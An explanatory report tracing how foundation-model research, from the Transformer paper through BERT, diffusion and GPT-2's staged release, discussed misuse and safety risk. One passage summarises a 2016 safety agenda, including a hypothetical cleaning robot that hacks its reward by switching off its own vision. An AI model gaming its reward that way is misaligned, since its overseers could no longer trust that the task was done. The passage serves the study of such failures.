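# How research on foundation models has described safety and misuse risks, from the Transformer paper to today's risk assessments

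## Foundation models and the kinds of risk they can pose

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that its developers or other people can adapt to many tasks. Most of today's chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on one. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for models that already existed, including BERT and GPT-3. Writers now apply it to earlier models too.

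Developers publish long assessments of the harm foundation models might do, and some laws require them to. The practice is recent. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current models, does not discuss misuse. Since then, people in the field have argued at length over who should consider harm, at what stage of the work, and with what evidence. Following that argument requires a few distinctions that they often leave unstated.

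### Architecture, model and product

Engineers distinguish between an architecture, a model and a product, though people loosely call any of them "an AI". Google Search involves all three. The Transformer is an architecture, a neural network design that specifies which calculations the network performs and in what order. It contains no knowledge. In 2018, Google researchers trained a network of this design on a large amount of text. The result, BERT, is a model, which consists of the design and its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run BERT, but on its own it does little that the public would want. Google then made BERT one of the signals its search engine relies on. Search is the product, and Bommasani and colleagues put its users at four billion.

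A product also has parts outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts wrote at the request of governments, describes filters that block harmful requests or answers. Two products can therefore use the same weights but have very different levels of protection.

People who work at these levels describe their responsibility differently. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers at companies, universities and open-source projects. A researcher with a general method for optimising models called its possible applications endless, and could think of no abuse that this method in particular would make possible. Another participant felt further from harm than a gunsmith, and compared their role to making "a piece of equipment that makes pipe", which somebody else had bought and used to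 make gun barrels. In the middle of the chain, an engineer who assembled translation demos from ready-made components said they were not fully responsible for the underlying framework, and left it to the client deploying the service to deal with biased translations. Closest to the user, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence customers spoke readily about which buyers the firm would turn away.

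Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and the participants did not, as a group, build foundation models. But the interviews help explain why a designer might write nothing about harm without meaning to hide anything. Widder and Nafus do not accept the participants' reasoning. They point out that a method that improves every application also improves the harmful ones, and that when each engineer takes harm to be the next person's job, nobody may end up addressing it. They doubt that longer checklists would help, because checklists are written as if one engineer could see and control the whole chain. They would rather have each developer answer for their actual working relationships.

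### Pretraining, adaptation and the missing intended use

Developers train a foundation model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from data that already contains the answers. BERT's developers, for example, hid words in ordinary sentences and trained the network to predict them from the surrounding words. This required no labelling by hand, so the training text could be almost unlimited. For a leading model today, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers or users then adapt the general model to a task. One way is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as X-ray images. Another is to describe the task in a written prompt, as users of GPT-3 could, which leaves the weights unchanged. Because adapting a model takes far less computing than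 pretraining one, many developers build on the same few models. By 2021, according to Bommasani and colleagues, almost every leading language system was adapted from one of a handful of foundation models and could inherit its defects.

This way of working disrupted an older approach to risk assessment. Engineers used to build a separate model for each problem, such as whether to approve a loan, what temperature to set, or whether an image shows a cancerous cell. As *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) puts it, "Model and use were effectively one and the same." Assessing a loan model therefore meant assessing the loan decision. A foundation model that summarises text may summarise a film review, where a mistake matters little, or a legal contract, where it could matter a great deal, and the model's weights don't determine which. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas*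 (2025) lists an incomplete definition of use as a risk in its own right.

Bommasani and colleagues called foundation models "unfinished intermediate objects" and admitted that it is easier to reason about a particular system with particular users. They still saw a role for the model's developer, and proposed testing the model on a representative set of likely uses and publishing the results, much as a supplier of metal or plastic publishes a data sheet without knowing what buyers will make.

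In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave a different reason for examining the model itself. They argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could do harm even in a setting that looks low-risk, so a regulator who examines only the setting would miss the danger. They wanted both assessed. The data-sheet approach works well enough for ordinary errors, whose severity depends on where they happen. But Shevlane and colleagues seem to have the better case for rare and very large harms, because a person who wants to do damage will not keep to the uses listed on the sheet.

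### Misuse, accident and structural risk

By the start of 2019, most writers on AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse is deliberate harm done with the technology, for instance with faked video, automated phishing messages or a drone turned into a bomb. An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, where a person misuses the technology or a machine fails. They added a third category, structural risk, for harm that arises because a technology changes the incentives and institutions around it, even if it works as designed and nobody abuses it.

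Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war even though the railways worked as intended. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence. If AI improved data analysis enough for one state to track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing its power to retaliate and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if AI was not used to fire any weapons.

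They also suggested telling the categories apart by asking whose behaviour would have to change. For misuse, it would be a malicious person's motives or access, and for accidents, an engineer's care or competence. A risk is structural if replacing any one person would leave the danger about as great as before.

A single event can involve several of these kinds of risk. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The death was an accident because nobody intended it, but better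 engineering alone would not have removed the pressure that led to it.

Some researchers object to the terms "accident" and "misuse" because of negligence of this sort. In a forum discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, participants considered whether catastrophes caused by carelessness, which nobody intends but somebody could have prevented, fit neither term. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that "accident" does not excuse anyone when the subject is a product. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah's usage is more convenient here, so harm through negligence counts as an accident, regardless of who was at fault.

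The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the three-way division, sorting risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. But developers do not treat the categories equally when they assess a model. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left structural risk out of their proposal because it depends so heavily on factors outside the model that testing the model reveals less about it. Assessments that rely on such tests will tend to cover misuse and accidents, and the omission of structural harm is not evidence that the harm is small.

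A further difficulty with misuse is dual use, meaning that the same capability serves beneficial and harmful ends. A system that writes working code can help to write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone to plan an attack. General-purpose training tends to produce both the beneficial and the harmful side, even when developers did not seek the latter, and they cannot easily remove it without losing something that honest users want. American policy has also used the term more narrowly. A 2023 executive order defined a class of "dual-use foundation models", which the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) roughly equates with the most advanced, or "frontier", models, although far weaker models are also dual-use in the ordinary sense.

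### Risk as likelihood and impact

To say that a model could help a criminal is to name a harm. To call it a risk of a certain size takes more, and for that, later assessments borrow from computer security. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), a manual from the US standards agency, defines risk as typically a function of the damage an event would do and the likelihood that it happens. NIST prescribes no particular way to combine them. The simplest is to multiply:

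risk = likelihood × impact

A hypothetical developer believes that its model has a 20% chance in a given year of enabling a wave of fraud that costs victims $5 million, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of enabling an attack on infrastructure that costs $20 billion. The expected loss from fraud is 0.2 × $5 million, or $1 million a year. The expected loss from the attack is 0.0001 × $20 billion, or $2 million a year. On these figures, the attack deserves more attention even though it is much less likely. If the 1-in-10,000 estimate is ten times too high, the expected loss from the attack falls to $200,000 and fraud becomes the larger expected loss. If the estimate is ten times too low, the expected loss from the attack rises to $20 million. The developer could check the fraud estimate against experience, but the ranking depends on the attack estimate, which has less evidence behind it.

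NIST cautions that risk assessments are often not precise measurements, and its manual gives a reason why misuse is especially hard to assess. Unlike a flood, an adversary who meets a safeguard may respond by waiting, looking for a softer target, adding resources or changing method, which NIST calls threat shifting. An assessor therefore needs an account of who might attack, by what steps and with what means. In AI this is usually called a threat model, and without one an estimate of likelihood has little basis. NIST also wrote for organisations assessing systems they run themselves. The developer of a foundation model may know neither the eventual product nor its users, so it has to guess at part of both terms in the formula.

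### AI safety research in 2016

This security apparatus was not prominent in what was called AI safety research when the Transformer appeared. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set out an agenda that later work often cites, was about accidents. It described these as cases where designers had some objective or task in mind and the system they built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". Much of the discussion concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program (an "agent") acts, receives a numerical reward and learns to get more of it.

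Amodei and colleagues used an office-cleaning robot as their running example. Its designers may give it the wrong objective. If they reward it only for completing the task, it may knock over a vase to finish faster, which is a negative side effect. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision, which is reward hacking. The objective may also be sound but impractical to check often, because the robot cannot ask whether someone still wants each object it finds. This is the problem of scalable oversight. The other two problems arise during learning. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits that worked in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

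The discussion of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) is typical of the paper's method. It considers subtracting from a robot's reward a penalty that grows with d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state of the world and its state at the start. This would lead the robot to resist every change, including those that other people make. The penalty could instead compare the present state with what it would have been had the robot done nothing, but doing nothing can be dangerous when the robot is halfway across a room with a heavy box. The paper works through several such proposals and suggests experiments, many of them in small artificial environments, but does not assess whether a particular system should be released.

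"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says little about language. It describes systems that only output a recommendation to people, such as speech systems, as having relatively limited potential to cause harm compared with machines that control industrial processes. It mentions in passing that a language model might produce offensive text while rating it unobjectionable. Misuse appears near the end under the heading "Abuse", one of six related topics that the paper considers important but leaves to others. The only reference there is to a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons.

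Research on translation and language architectures was a separate literature, although researchers in the two fields had some contact. Amodei and colleagues thanked Quoc Le and Ilya Sutskever, who had co-written an influential 2014 paper on neural translation, for discussions. Translation papers reported how well a system translated, while safety papers examined how an agent might go wrong in pursuit of a goal. Neither dealt mainly with the misuse of general language models. Safety researchers later took a wider view of their field. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a 2022 survey also covered monitoring and systemic effects.

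The eight cases below run from the architecture papers to the dispute over models whose weights anyone can download. For each case, this report examines what researchers assessed (a design, a trained model or a product in use), which harms they named, what evidence they gave, and what decision, if any, depended on the assessment.

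## The Transformer paper and later architecture papers

In 2017, eight researchers at Google designed the Transformer to produce better translations with less computing. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) explains how the Transformer works, reports its results on two translation benchmarks and one grammar task, and lists plans for further research. It does not discuss misuse, accidents or any other harm to people.

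Some people in the field explain this lack of risk discussion by saying that a general method isn't tied to a particular use, so there is nothing to assess. Others reply that treating a method as neutral is itself a choice. To judge between these views, readers need some idea of what the Transformer does and what its designers wanted it for.

### How self-attention works

Most leading translation systems before the Transformer were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, illustrated this approach's weakness with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". "Bank" could mean a financial institution until the network reaches "river", several steps later. The more steps separate two related words, the harder it is for a recurrent network to learn the connection.

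Self-attention connects the words directly. For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To build a new representation of "bank", it multiplies the query for "bank" by the key for each word in the sentence, which gives each word a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The new representation is the average of all the values, using those weights. For a whole sentence at once, the calculation is

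Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V are tables with one row per word, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key.

Suppose "bank" scores 2 with "river" and 0 with both "crossing" and "arrived", using invented numbers and leaving out the rest of the sentence. Softmax raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. The powers are 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.39, so "river" gets a weight of about 0.79 and the other two words get about 0.11 each. The new representation of "bank" therefore consists mostly of information from "river".

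Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 entries (dₖ = 64), so typical scores would be around 8 in size, and softmax would put nearly all the attention on one word. They suspected that the network would then learn very slowly, because small changes to its weights would hardly affect the result. Dividing by 8 brings the typical size back to around 1.

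The full design runs eight of these calculations, called "heads", side by side so that each can pick up different relationships, and repeats the process through six layers. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model adds a pattern of sine and cosine values to mark each word's position. A second stack of six layers produces the translation.

The gain in speed came during training. A recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next, so a sentence of 50 words takes 50 steps in sequence, however many processors are available. A self-attention layer processes all the positions at once. The correct translation is already known during training, so the Transformer can predict every word at once, with a mask that hides later words from each prediction. The Transformer loses this advantage when it translates a new sentence, because it has to produce the words one by one.

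Self-attention compares every word with every other, so the computation it needs rises steeply with the length of the text. For a sentence of n words, each represented by d numbers, the work in a layer grows roughly with n² × d, compared with n × d² for a recurrent layer. With 50 words and 512 numbers per word, that is about 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for a recurrent layer. With 5,000 words, self-attention needs about ten times as many operations as a recurrent layer. Vaswani and colleagues were translating sentences, which are short enough for self-attention to need fewer operations.

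People call the Transformer a general method because nothing in the formula is specific to translation or even to language. The rows of the tables could represent pieces of an image or moments in a recording.

### What the designers wanted it for

Vaswani and colleagues trained the larger version of the Transformer for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors (GPUs). On a standard English-to-German test it scored 28.4 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation's wording matches human versions, compared with 26.36 for the best earlier system. On English to French it scored 41.8, half a point above the previous best system, with about a fiftieth of that system's estimated computing. A smaller version, trained in 12 hours, also beat every earlier system on English to German.

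"Attention Is All You Need" also tested whether the Transformer worked on parsing, the task of dividing a sentence into its grammatical phrases. With extra training data and little adaptation, the model scored 92.7 out of 100, close to the 93.3 of the best specialised parser. The paper described plans to extend the Transformer to images, audio and video.

The remark closest to a safety concern is about interpretability, or how well people can understand what a model does internally. Vaswani and colleagues suggested "as side benefit" that self-attention might produce more interpretable models, because people can inspect which words receive weight. Some attention heads seemed to follow sentence structure. Uszkoreit gave the example of two nearly identical sentences in which the pronoun "it" refers to an animal in one and a street in the other, so French needs a different gender in each. The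 Transformer translated both correctly, and its attention weights shifted from one noun to the other. The purpose here was to understand translation, though safety researchers later took a strong interest in looking inside models.

Google made the training code public. Uszkoreit told readers they could train their own Transformers with "just a few commands" and looked forward to seeing what they would do. Neither the post nor the paper mentions any assessment of harm behind the decision to publish. The release was narrower than many later ones because people got a design and the software to train it but still had to supply the data and computing power. Training the smaller model took half a day on eight GPUs, which many university groups could manage.

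### GPT-1 and BERT

A year later, in 2018, the AI company OpenAI released the model now called GPT-1. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues presented it in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They wanted a single representation of language that would transfer to many tasks with little adaptation. They first trained a Transformer to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them adventure, fantasy and romance. They then fine-tuned it for each task with labelled examples, adding very little to the network.

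They cited a shortage of labelled data as the reason, though OpenAI wrote in a blog post that the practical uses of learning without labels were often still limited. The tests included exam questions for school pupils and choosing the right ending for a short story. GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 datasets. On one of the smallest datasets, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 56% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for an earlier system.

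As the paper's title indicates, Radford and colleagues presented their work as a contribution to understanding language. But they trained the model to predict the next word, and a model that can do this can also write. Their tests measured how well it answered questions and classified sentences, so they gave little information about what somebody could do with its writing. The ability to write worried OpenAI when it built GPT-2 the following year.

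BERT, Google's model of the same year, had a different limitation in that it was not designed to write text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the network to predict 15% of the word pieces in each passage from the text on both sides, usually after replacing them with a blank marker. They also trained it to tell whether pairs of sentences were consecutive in the original text, as half of them were. This training made the model good at judging and labelling text, but Devlin and colleagues noted that researchers use the left-to-right variety of Transformer to generate it.

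The BERT paper reported the best results up to that point on eleven language tasks. On one test of finding answers in Wikipedia passages, a combination of BERT models scored 93.2, above the human score of 91.2. The paper's main text has no passage on misuse or harm to people. It uses the word "harmful" to describe a technical restriction. According to the paper, a network that can use only the words to the left of each word may do much worse at answering questions.

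The GPT-1 and BERT papers both contributed methods and presented particular trained models, and Devlin and colleagues published BERT for anyone to download. Readers of the Transformer paper had to train their own network, but a BERT user could start from the published model and reproduce any of the paper's results in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

A cheap, accurate text classifier is useful for search and customer service, but it could also help a censor sort messages by political opinion. Devlin and colleagues could not have known who would use one for either purpose, but they had a trained model that they or others could have tested for such uses. The argument that there was only an abstract method to examine was therefore weaker than it had been for the Transformer.

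### A diffusion paper that does discuss harm

Two years later, another paper about a general method did include a discussion of harm. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that diffusion, an existing idea, could produce high-quality images. Many image generators now use this approach. The paper's network borrowed parts of the Transformer, including self-attention and the use of sine waves to encode position.

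A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The researchers take a training image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from close to 1 towards 0 over 1,000 steps, so the image gradually disappears. At a randomly chosen step t, the network receives the noisy image and estimates the noise ε. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the noise actually added. To create a new image, the network starts with pure noise. At each of the 1,000 steps, it removes a little of the estimated noise, with a small random adjustment.

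Like the Transformer, this procedure does not depend on a particular subject matter. Ho and colleagues applied it to small pictures of objects and animals, and to pictures of bedrooms, churches and celebrities' faces. They thought it could be useful for compressing data, for learning from unlabelled data, and for art, photography and music.

The paper's "Broader Impact" section lists these benefits after several harms. People could use generated images and videos of prominent figures for political purposes. People had long faked pictures by hand, but according to the paper, models like the one it described made this easier. Generated images still had subtle flaws that made them detectable, though better models might remove those flaws. Models also reflect the biases of their training data, which are difficult to remove from large collections gathered automatically from the internet. If generated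 images spread online, they could reinforce those biases.

In the terms used earlier in this report, the political fakes are misuse and the biased output is an accident. The spread of generated images across the internet and into the training data of later models is partly a structural risk, because it could happen without any one person doing anything wrong. Ho and colleagues covered this range in three paragraphs and also touched on how much their work added to what people could already do.

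Their discussion still fell far short of a risk assessment. They cited evidence that detectors could recognise the generated images of the time, but they did not estimate how likely any of the harms was or say who might cause them. They also did not connect the danger of fake public figures to the celebrity faces in their own experiments. They made their code public and introduced no safeguards or restrictions.

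Much of what Ho and colleagues wrote about harms would also fit a paper about a different kind of image generator. They acknowledged this when they wrote that their work might amplify whatever effects generative models already had. A critic could take this as proof that statements about general methods are uninformative. It may equally suggest that the harms belong to a family of methods, and that someone could assess them once for the family and then ask what each new paper adds.

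### A study of one hundred influential papers

A few well-known papers cannot show whether it was normal to leave out risks. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined a larger sample of a hundred of the most-cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019.

The six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every quality that the writers treated as desirable, such as accuracy or speed. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them. They also graded how well each paper connected its work to a need in society and how far it considered negative effects.

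| Discussion of negative effects | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No mention | 98% |
| Mention without discussion | 1% |
| Discussion | 1% |
| Discussion that deepens understanding of the harm | 0% |

By contrast, 96% of the papers presented performance as a merit, 89% did so for generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) and 84% for efficiency. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

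*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, by Rowan Zellers and colleagues, discussed negative effects, and its whole subject was a form of misuse. The paper that introduced SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, only mentioned them. The other 98 included several successors to GPT-1 and BERT, such as XLNet and MASS, and work on creating realistic video. Birhane and colleagues found it especially striking that papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video omitted harms that other researchers had already studied.

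Because this grading involves judgement, Birhane and colleagues had pairs of annotators independently grade 40% of the papers. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement was substantial on negative effects (0.79) and on the connection to society's needs (0.60), but only moderate on which values each paper expressed (0.45). The 0.79 probably depends on very few papers, since nearly all belonged in the same category. Even so, another team reading these papers would be unlikely to find that discussing harm was common.

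It is less clear how far the result extends beyond the hundred papers. Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because these were likely to be informative, and such papers influence what newcomers think a good paper looks like. But the sample was not random, so the 98% is not an estimate for machine learning as a whole. The team also skipped the middle sections of each paper and could have missed remarks about harm there.

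About half of the papers were ten years older than the rest, from a time when machine learning had fewer uses outside research. Both papers that at least mentioned harm were from 2019, so the share for the two later years alone was about 4%, which is still very low. The sample does not include the Transformer paper, which is from 2017, or BERT, which appeared at a different conference.

A larger study supports part of these findings. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 using lists of words associated with particular values. They found that researchers in AI fields such as computer vision tended to emphasise performance, generalisability and novelty, so this emphasis was not limited to the most-cited papers. However, they did not count discussions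 of harm, which are unlikely to appear in abstracts. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic methods, but found that these missed values that writers expressed indirectly.

### Whether there is anything to assess

Birhane and colleagues list several common arguments for leaving harm out of a technical paper: long-term effects are too hard to predict, they lie outside a machine-learning researcher's expertise, or the fault belongs to whoever applies a method with bad data. A closely related argument is that a general method has no particular use to assess. Conference rules later gave this argument some official standing by exempting certain general methods.

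This argument is convincing for some papers, such as a proof about how fast a training procedure converges, which doesn't evidently harm anyone. Even for the Transformer, nobody in 2017 could have sensibly estimated the likelihood of a given harm, let alone its size, because nobody had yet built the model that a criminal might use.

Generality does not seem to fully explain why the papers said so little about harms, because many that mentioned a benefit still mentioned no harm. Of the hundred papers, 68 did not mention any need in society, as one would expect if their methods were too abstract to have identifiable uses. The other 32 did, but according to the scores that Birhane and colleagues published for individual papers, only one of them, the paper on fake news, also mentioned a possible harm.

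One of the 31, *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, is similar to BERT. In it, Alexis Conneau and Guillaume Lample extended pretraining to many languages, and Birhane and colleagues gave them the highest grade for explaining why society needed the work. Their method was as general as BERT's, but they still described who would benefit. To a lesser degree, Vaswani and colleagues could also have described the Transformer's effects on society. They had chosen translation, so they could have discussed mistranslation, or governments reading foreign-language messages in bulk, without having to guess about chatbots.

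Many of these references to society were thin. Of the 32 papers, 17 stated a need without explaining how the work would serve it. A sentence about medical imaging in an introduction may be little more than a courtesy to the reader. One could reasonably object that a matching sentence about harm would be just as thin. That is a good argument against requiring such sentences, but it does not show that there were no harms to discuss.

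Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that the supposedly technical goals of machine learning are themselves choices about whom to serve. Accuracy is one of their examples. Researchers usually calculate it as an average in which every test case counts equally. If 95% of the cases come from one group of people and 5% from another, a system that is right about everyone in the first group and wrong about everyone in the second scores 95%. Researchers could instead report the accuracy for the worst-served group, which here would be 0%.

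Birhane and colleagues' discussion of efficiency applies more directly to the Transformer. In the papers they read, writers more often valued efficiency because it allowed larger models or more data than because it saved resources or made research affordable for people with little money. They conclude that this favours organisations that already have the most computing power. They also found that the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019.

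The early Transformer papers fit the first half of that argument. Vaswani and colleagues presented lower training costs as one of their main results and reported that bigger models did better. Their larger model had 213 million parameters, or weights. The following year, Devlin and colleagues trained a BERT model with 340 million and emphasised how much "extreme model sizes" helped. Researchers were using cheaper training to build larger models rather than to spend less. Yet the same researchers released their code and, with BERT, the trained model, so that groups without Google's resources could build on them. Reading papers for the values they express cannot settle whether the outcome concentrated power or spread it.

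Convention may explain the silence on misuse better than individual choice does, since 98 papers out of a hundred left the subject out and none gave a reason. Writers had limited space and were trying to satisfy reviewers who would ask about accuracy. There is no sign that Vaswani and colleagues considered a passage on misuse and rejected it.

Conventions can change quickly, as two papers on image generation suggest. At NeurIPS in 2018, Durk Kingma and Prafulla Dhariwal presented Glow, a general technique for generating images. Birhane and colleagues found no mention of negative effects in the Glow paper. By the time Ho and colleagues presented diffusion at the same conference in 2020, NeurIPS had begun to require statements on broader impact, and their paper discussed political fakes and bias. Two papers cannot prove that the rule made the difference, but generality cannot explain why only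 one of them discussed harm, because diffusion was no less general than Glow.

On this evidence, the claim that a general method cannot be assessed is only partly right. Researchers can usually identify the kinds of harm a method might cause, because they can say what it makes cheaper or better and what sort of output it produces. A technique for generating realistic images raises the problem of forgery, as Ho and colleagues recognised, and a technique for classifying text raises the problem of surveillance. But researchers usually cannot say how often the harm will occur or how severe it will be, because that depends on models and products that do not yet exist.

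A good statement of this kind would probably not have changed what Google did with the Transformer. Other researchers were already using self-attention for summarising and reading comprehension, so keeping the new design secret might only have delayed its spread. Google would also have weighed an immediate improvement in translation against dangers nobody could yet demonstrate. Developers of a trained model are in a better position because they can run it and examine its output before deciding whether to release the weights.

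## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but declined to release the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, abuse and spam. Over the next nine months it published four versions, from the smallest to the largest, and looked for signs of harm between releases, an approach it called staged release. Unlike the architecture papers, OpenAI's assessment concerned a trained model that people could run, and OpenAI relied on that assessment to make a decision about publication.

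### How malicious use became a publication question

In 2016, research on AI safety was mostly about accidents. That year, the researcher Ian Goodfellow used the phrase "malicious use of AI" in an answer he posted online. This is the earliest use that Shevlane found for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work. Goodfellow thought people in the field worried too much about machines pursuing goals nobody intended. He thought that because people have conflicting goals, some would build AI to do things that others would consider harmful.

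In 2018, Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors, many of them from Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, published a long report called *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Their definition of malicious use included any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They argued that AI is dual-use and that it spreads quickly because researchers often publish their code and others can reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. They therefore asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing a result or withhold it, but they did not answer the question.

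OpenAI, then a non-profit, came closer to an answer in its Charter later that year, which said it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI lab was making this argument in public.

Staged release went against the field's habits, which Shevlane describes as a "knowledge-control regime", a concept from the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner's study of the Human Genome Project. Such a regime is a formal or informal arrangement that determines who may have, use or pass on knowledge and what they owe others in return. Patents and therapist-patient confidentiality are examples. In AI, the main regime was the conference paper. Anyone could build on a published paper as long as they cited it, and researchers expected one another to put their code and trained models online. This arrangement didn't require anyone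 to consider risk, and staged release was an attempt to add that requirement.

Shevlane studied the attempt as it happened, using 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, blog posts and thousands of tweets. Most of the researchers Shevlane emailed did not reply, and those who did were probably more interested in risk and publication than their colleagues. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how particular decisions came about than of what the field believed.

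### The February announcement

GPT-2 had the same basic design as GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and learned to predict the next word in eight million web pages. Given an opening about scientists discovering English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a plausible news story quoting a biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that a good sample usually took a few tries, and that about half the attempts were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit.

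The announcement listed writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition as beneficial uses. It also listed four malicious uses: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI argued that models like GPT-2, along with tools for faking images, audio and video, were making disinformation cheaper. It did not estimate how much cheaper, or how likely any of the four misuses was.

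OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and admitted, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first.

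The decision rested largely on informal tests. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered sitting in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, then posting the results for colleagues, who became more worried. Cameron also gave two reasons that had little to do with GPT-2's own dangers. Staff wanted the field to start changing its publication habits before it built more dangerous models. They also wanted to shape the discussion before a competitor released something similar, having noticed a Google blog post in January that mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting application.

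In February, it was unclear whether the larger models would ever come out. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in an update in May.

| 2019 | Model released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four models, and a simple detector |
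| August | 774 million | First version of a report on social impacts, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a stronger detector |

OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower figures for the three smaller models, such as 117 million for the first.

In May, OpenAI explained why it was releasing the second model. It considered the risk of misuse higher than for the first model but much lower than for the largest, and it believed many others could already train something equally capable. It also listed, without saying how it weighed them, factors such as how easily different users could produce coherent text, how much human help this took, and whether anyone had misused the smaller model.

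### Who might misuse the model

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), published in November, was the fullest assessment. It divided potential attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. OpenAI used these tiers again for GPT-3. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill or money, who might act out of ideology or curiosity, such as the internet users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive tweets. People in the middle tier could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a bot that fills forums with spam. The top tier consisted of "advanced persistent threats", well-funded and highly skilled groups with long-term aims, often working for states.

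OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The participants seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, which suggests that the warning itself drew some of the attention OpenAI was worried about. By November, some people had talked about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or documentation for doing so.

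This is reasonable evidence about the lowest tier, whose members often organise in public and are the least able to do serious damage. It is weak evidence about the top tier, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. They considered top-tier groups the most likely to have both the resources and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and said that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

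OpenAI also gave outside researchers at four institutions access to the larger models. The agreements required the institutions to report every four weeks and to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds.

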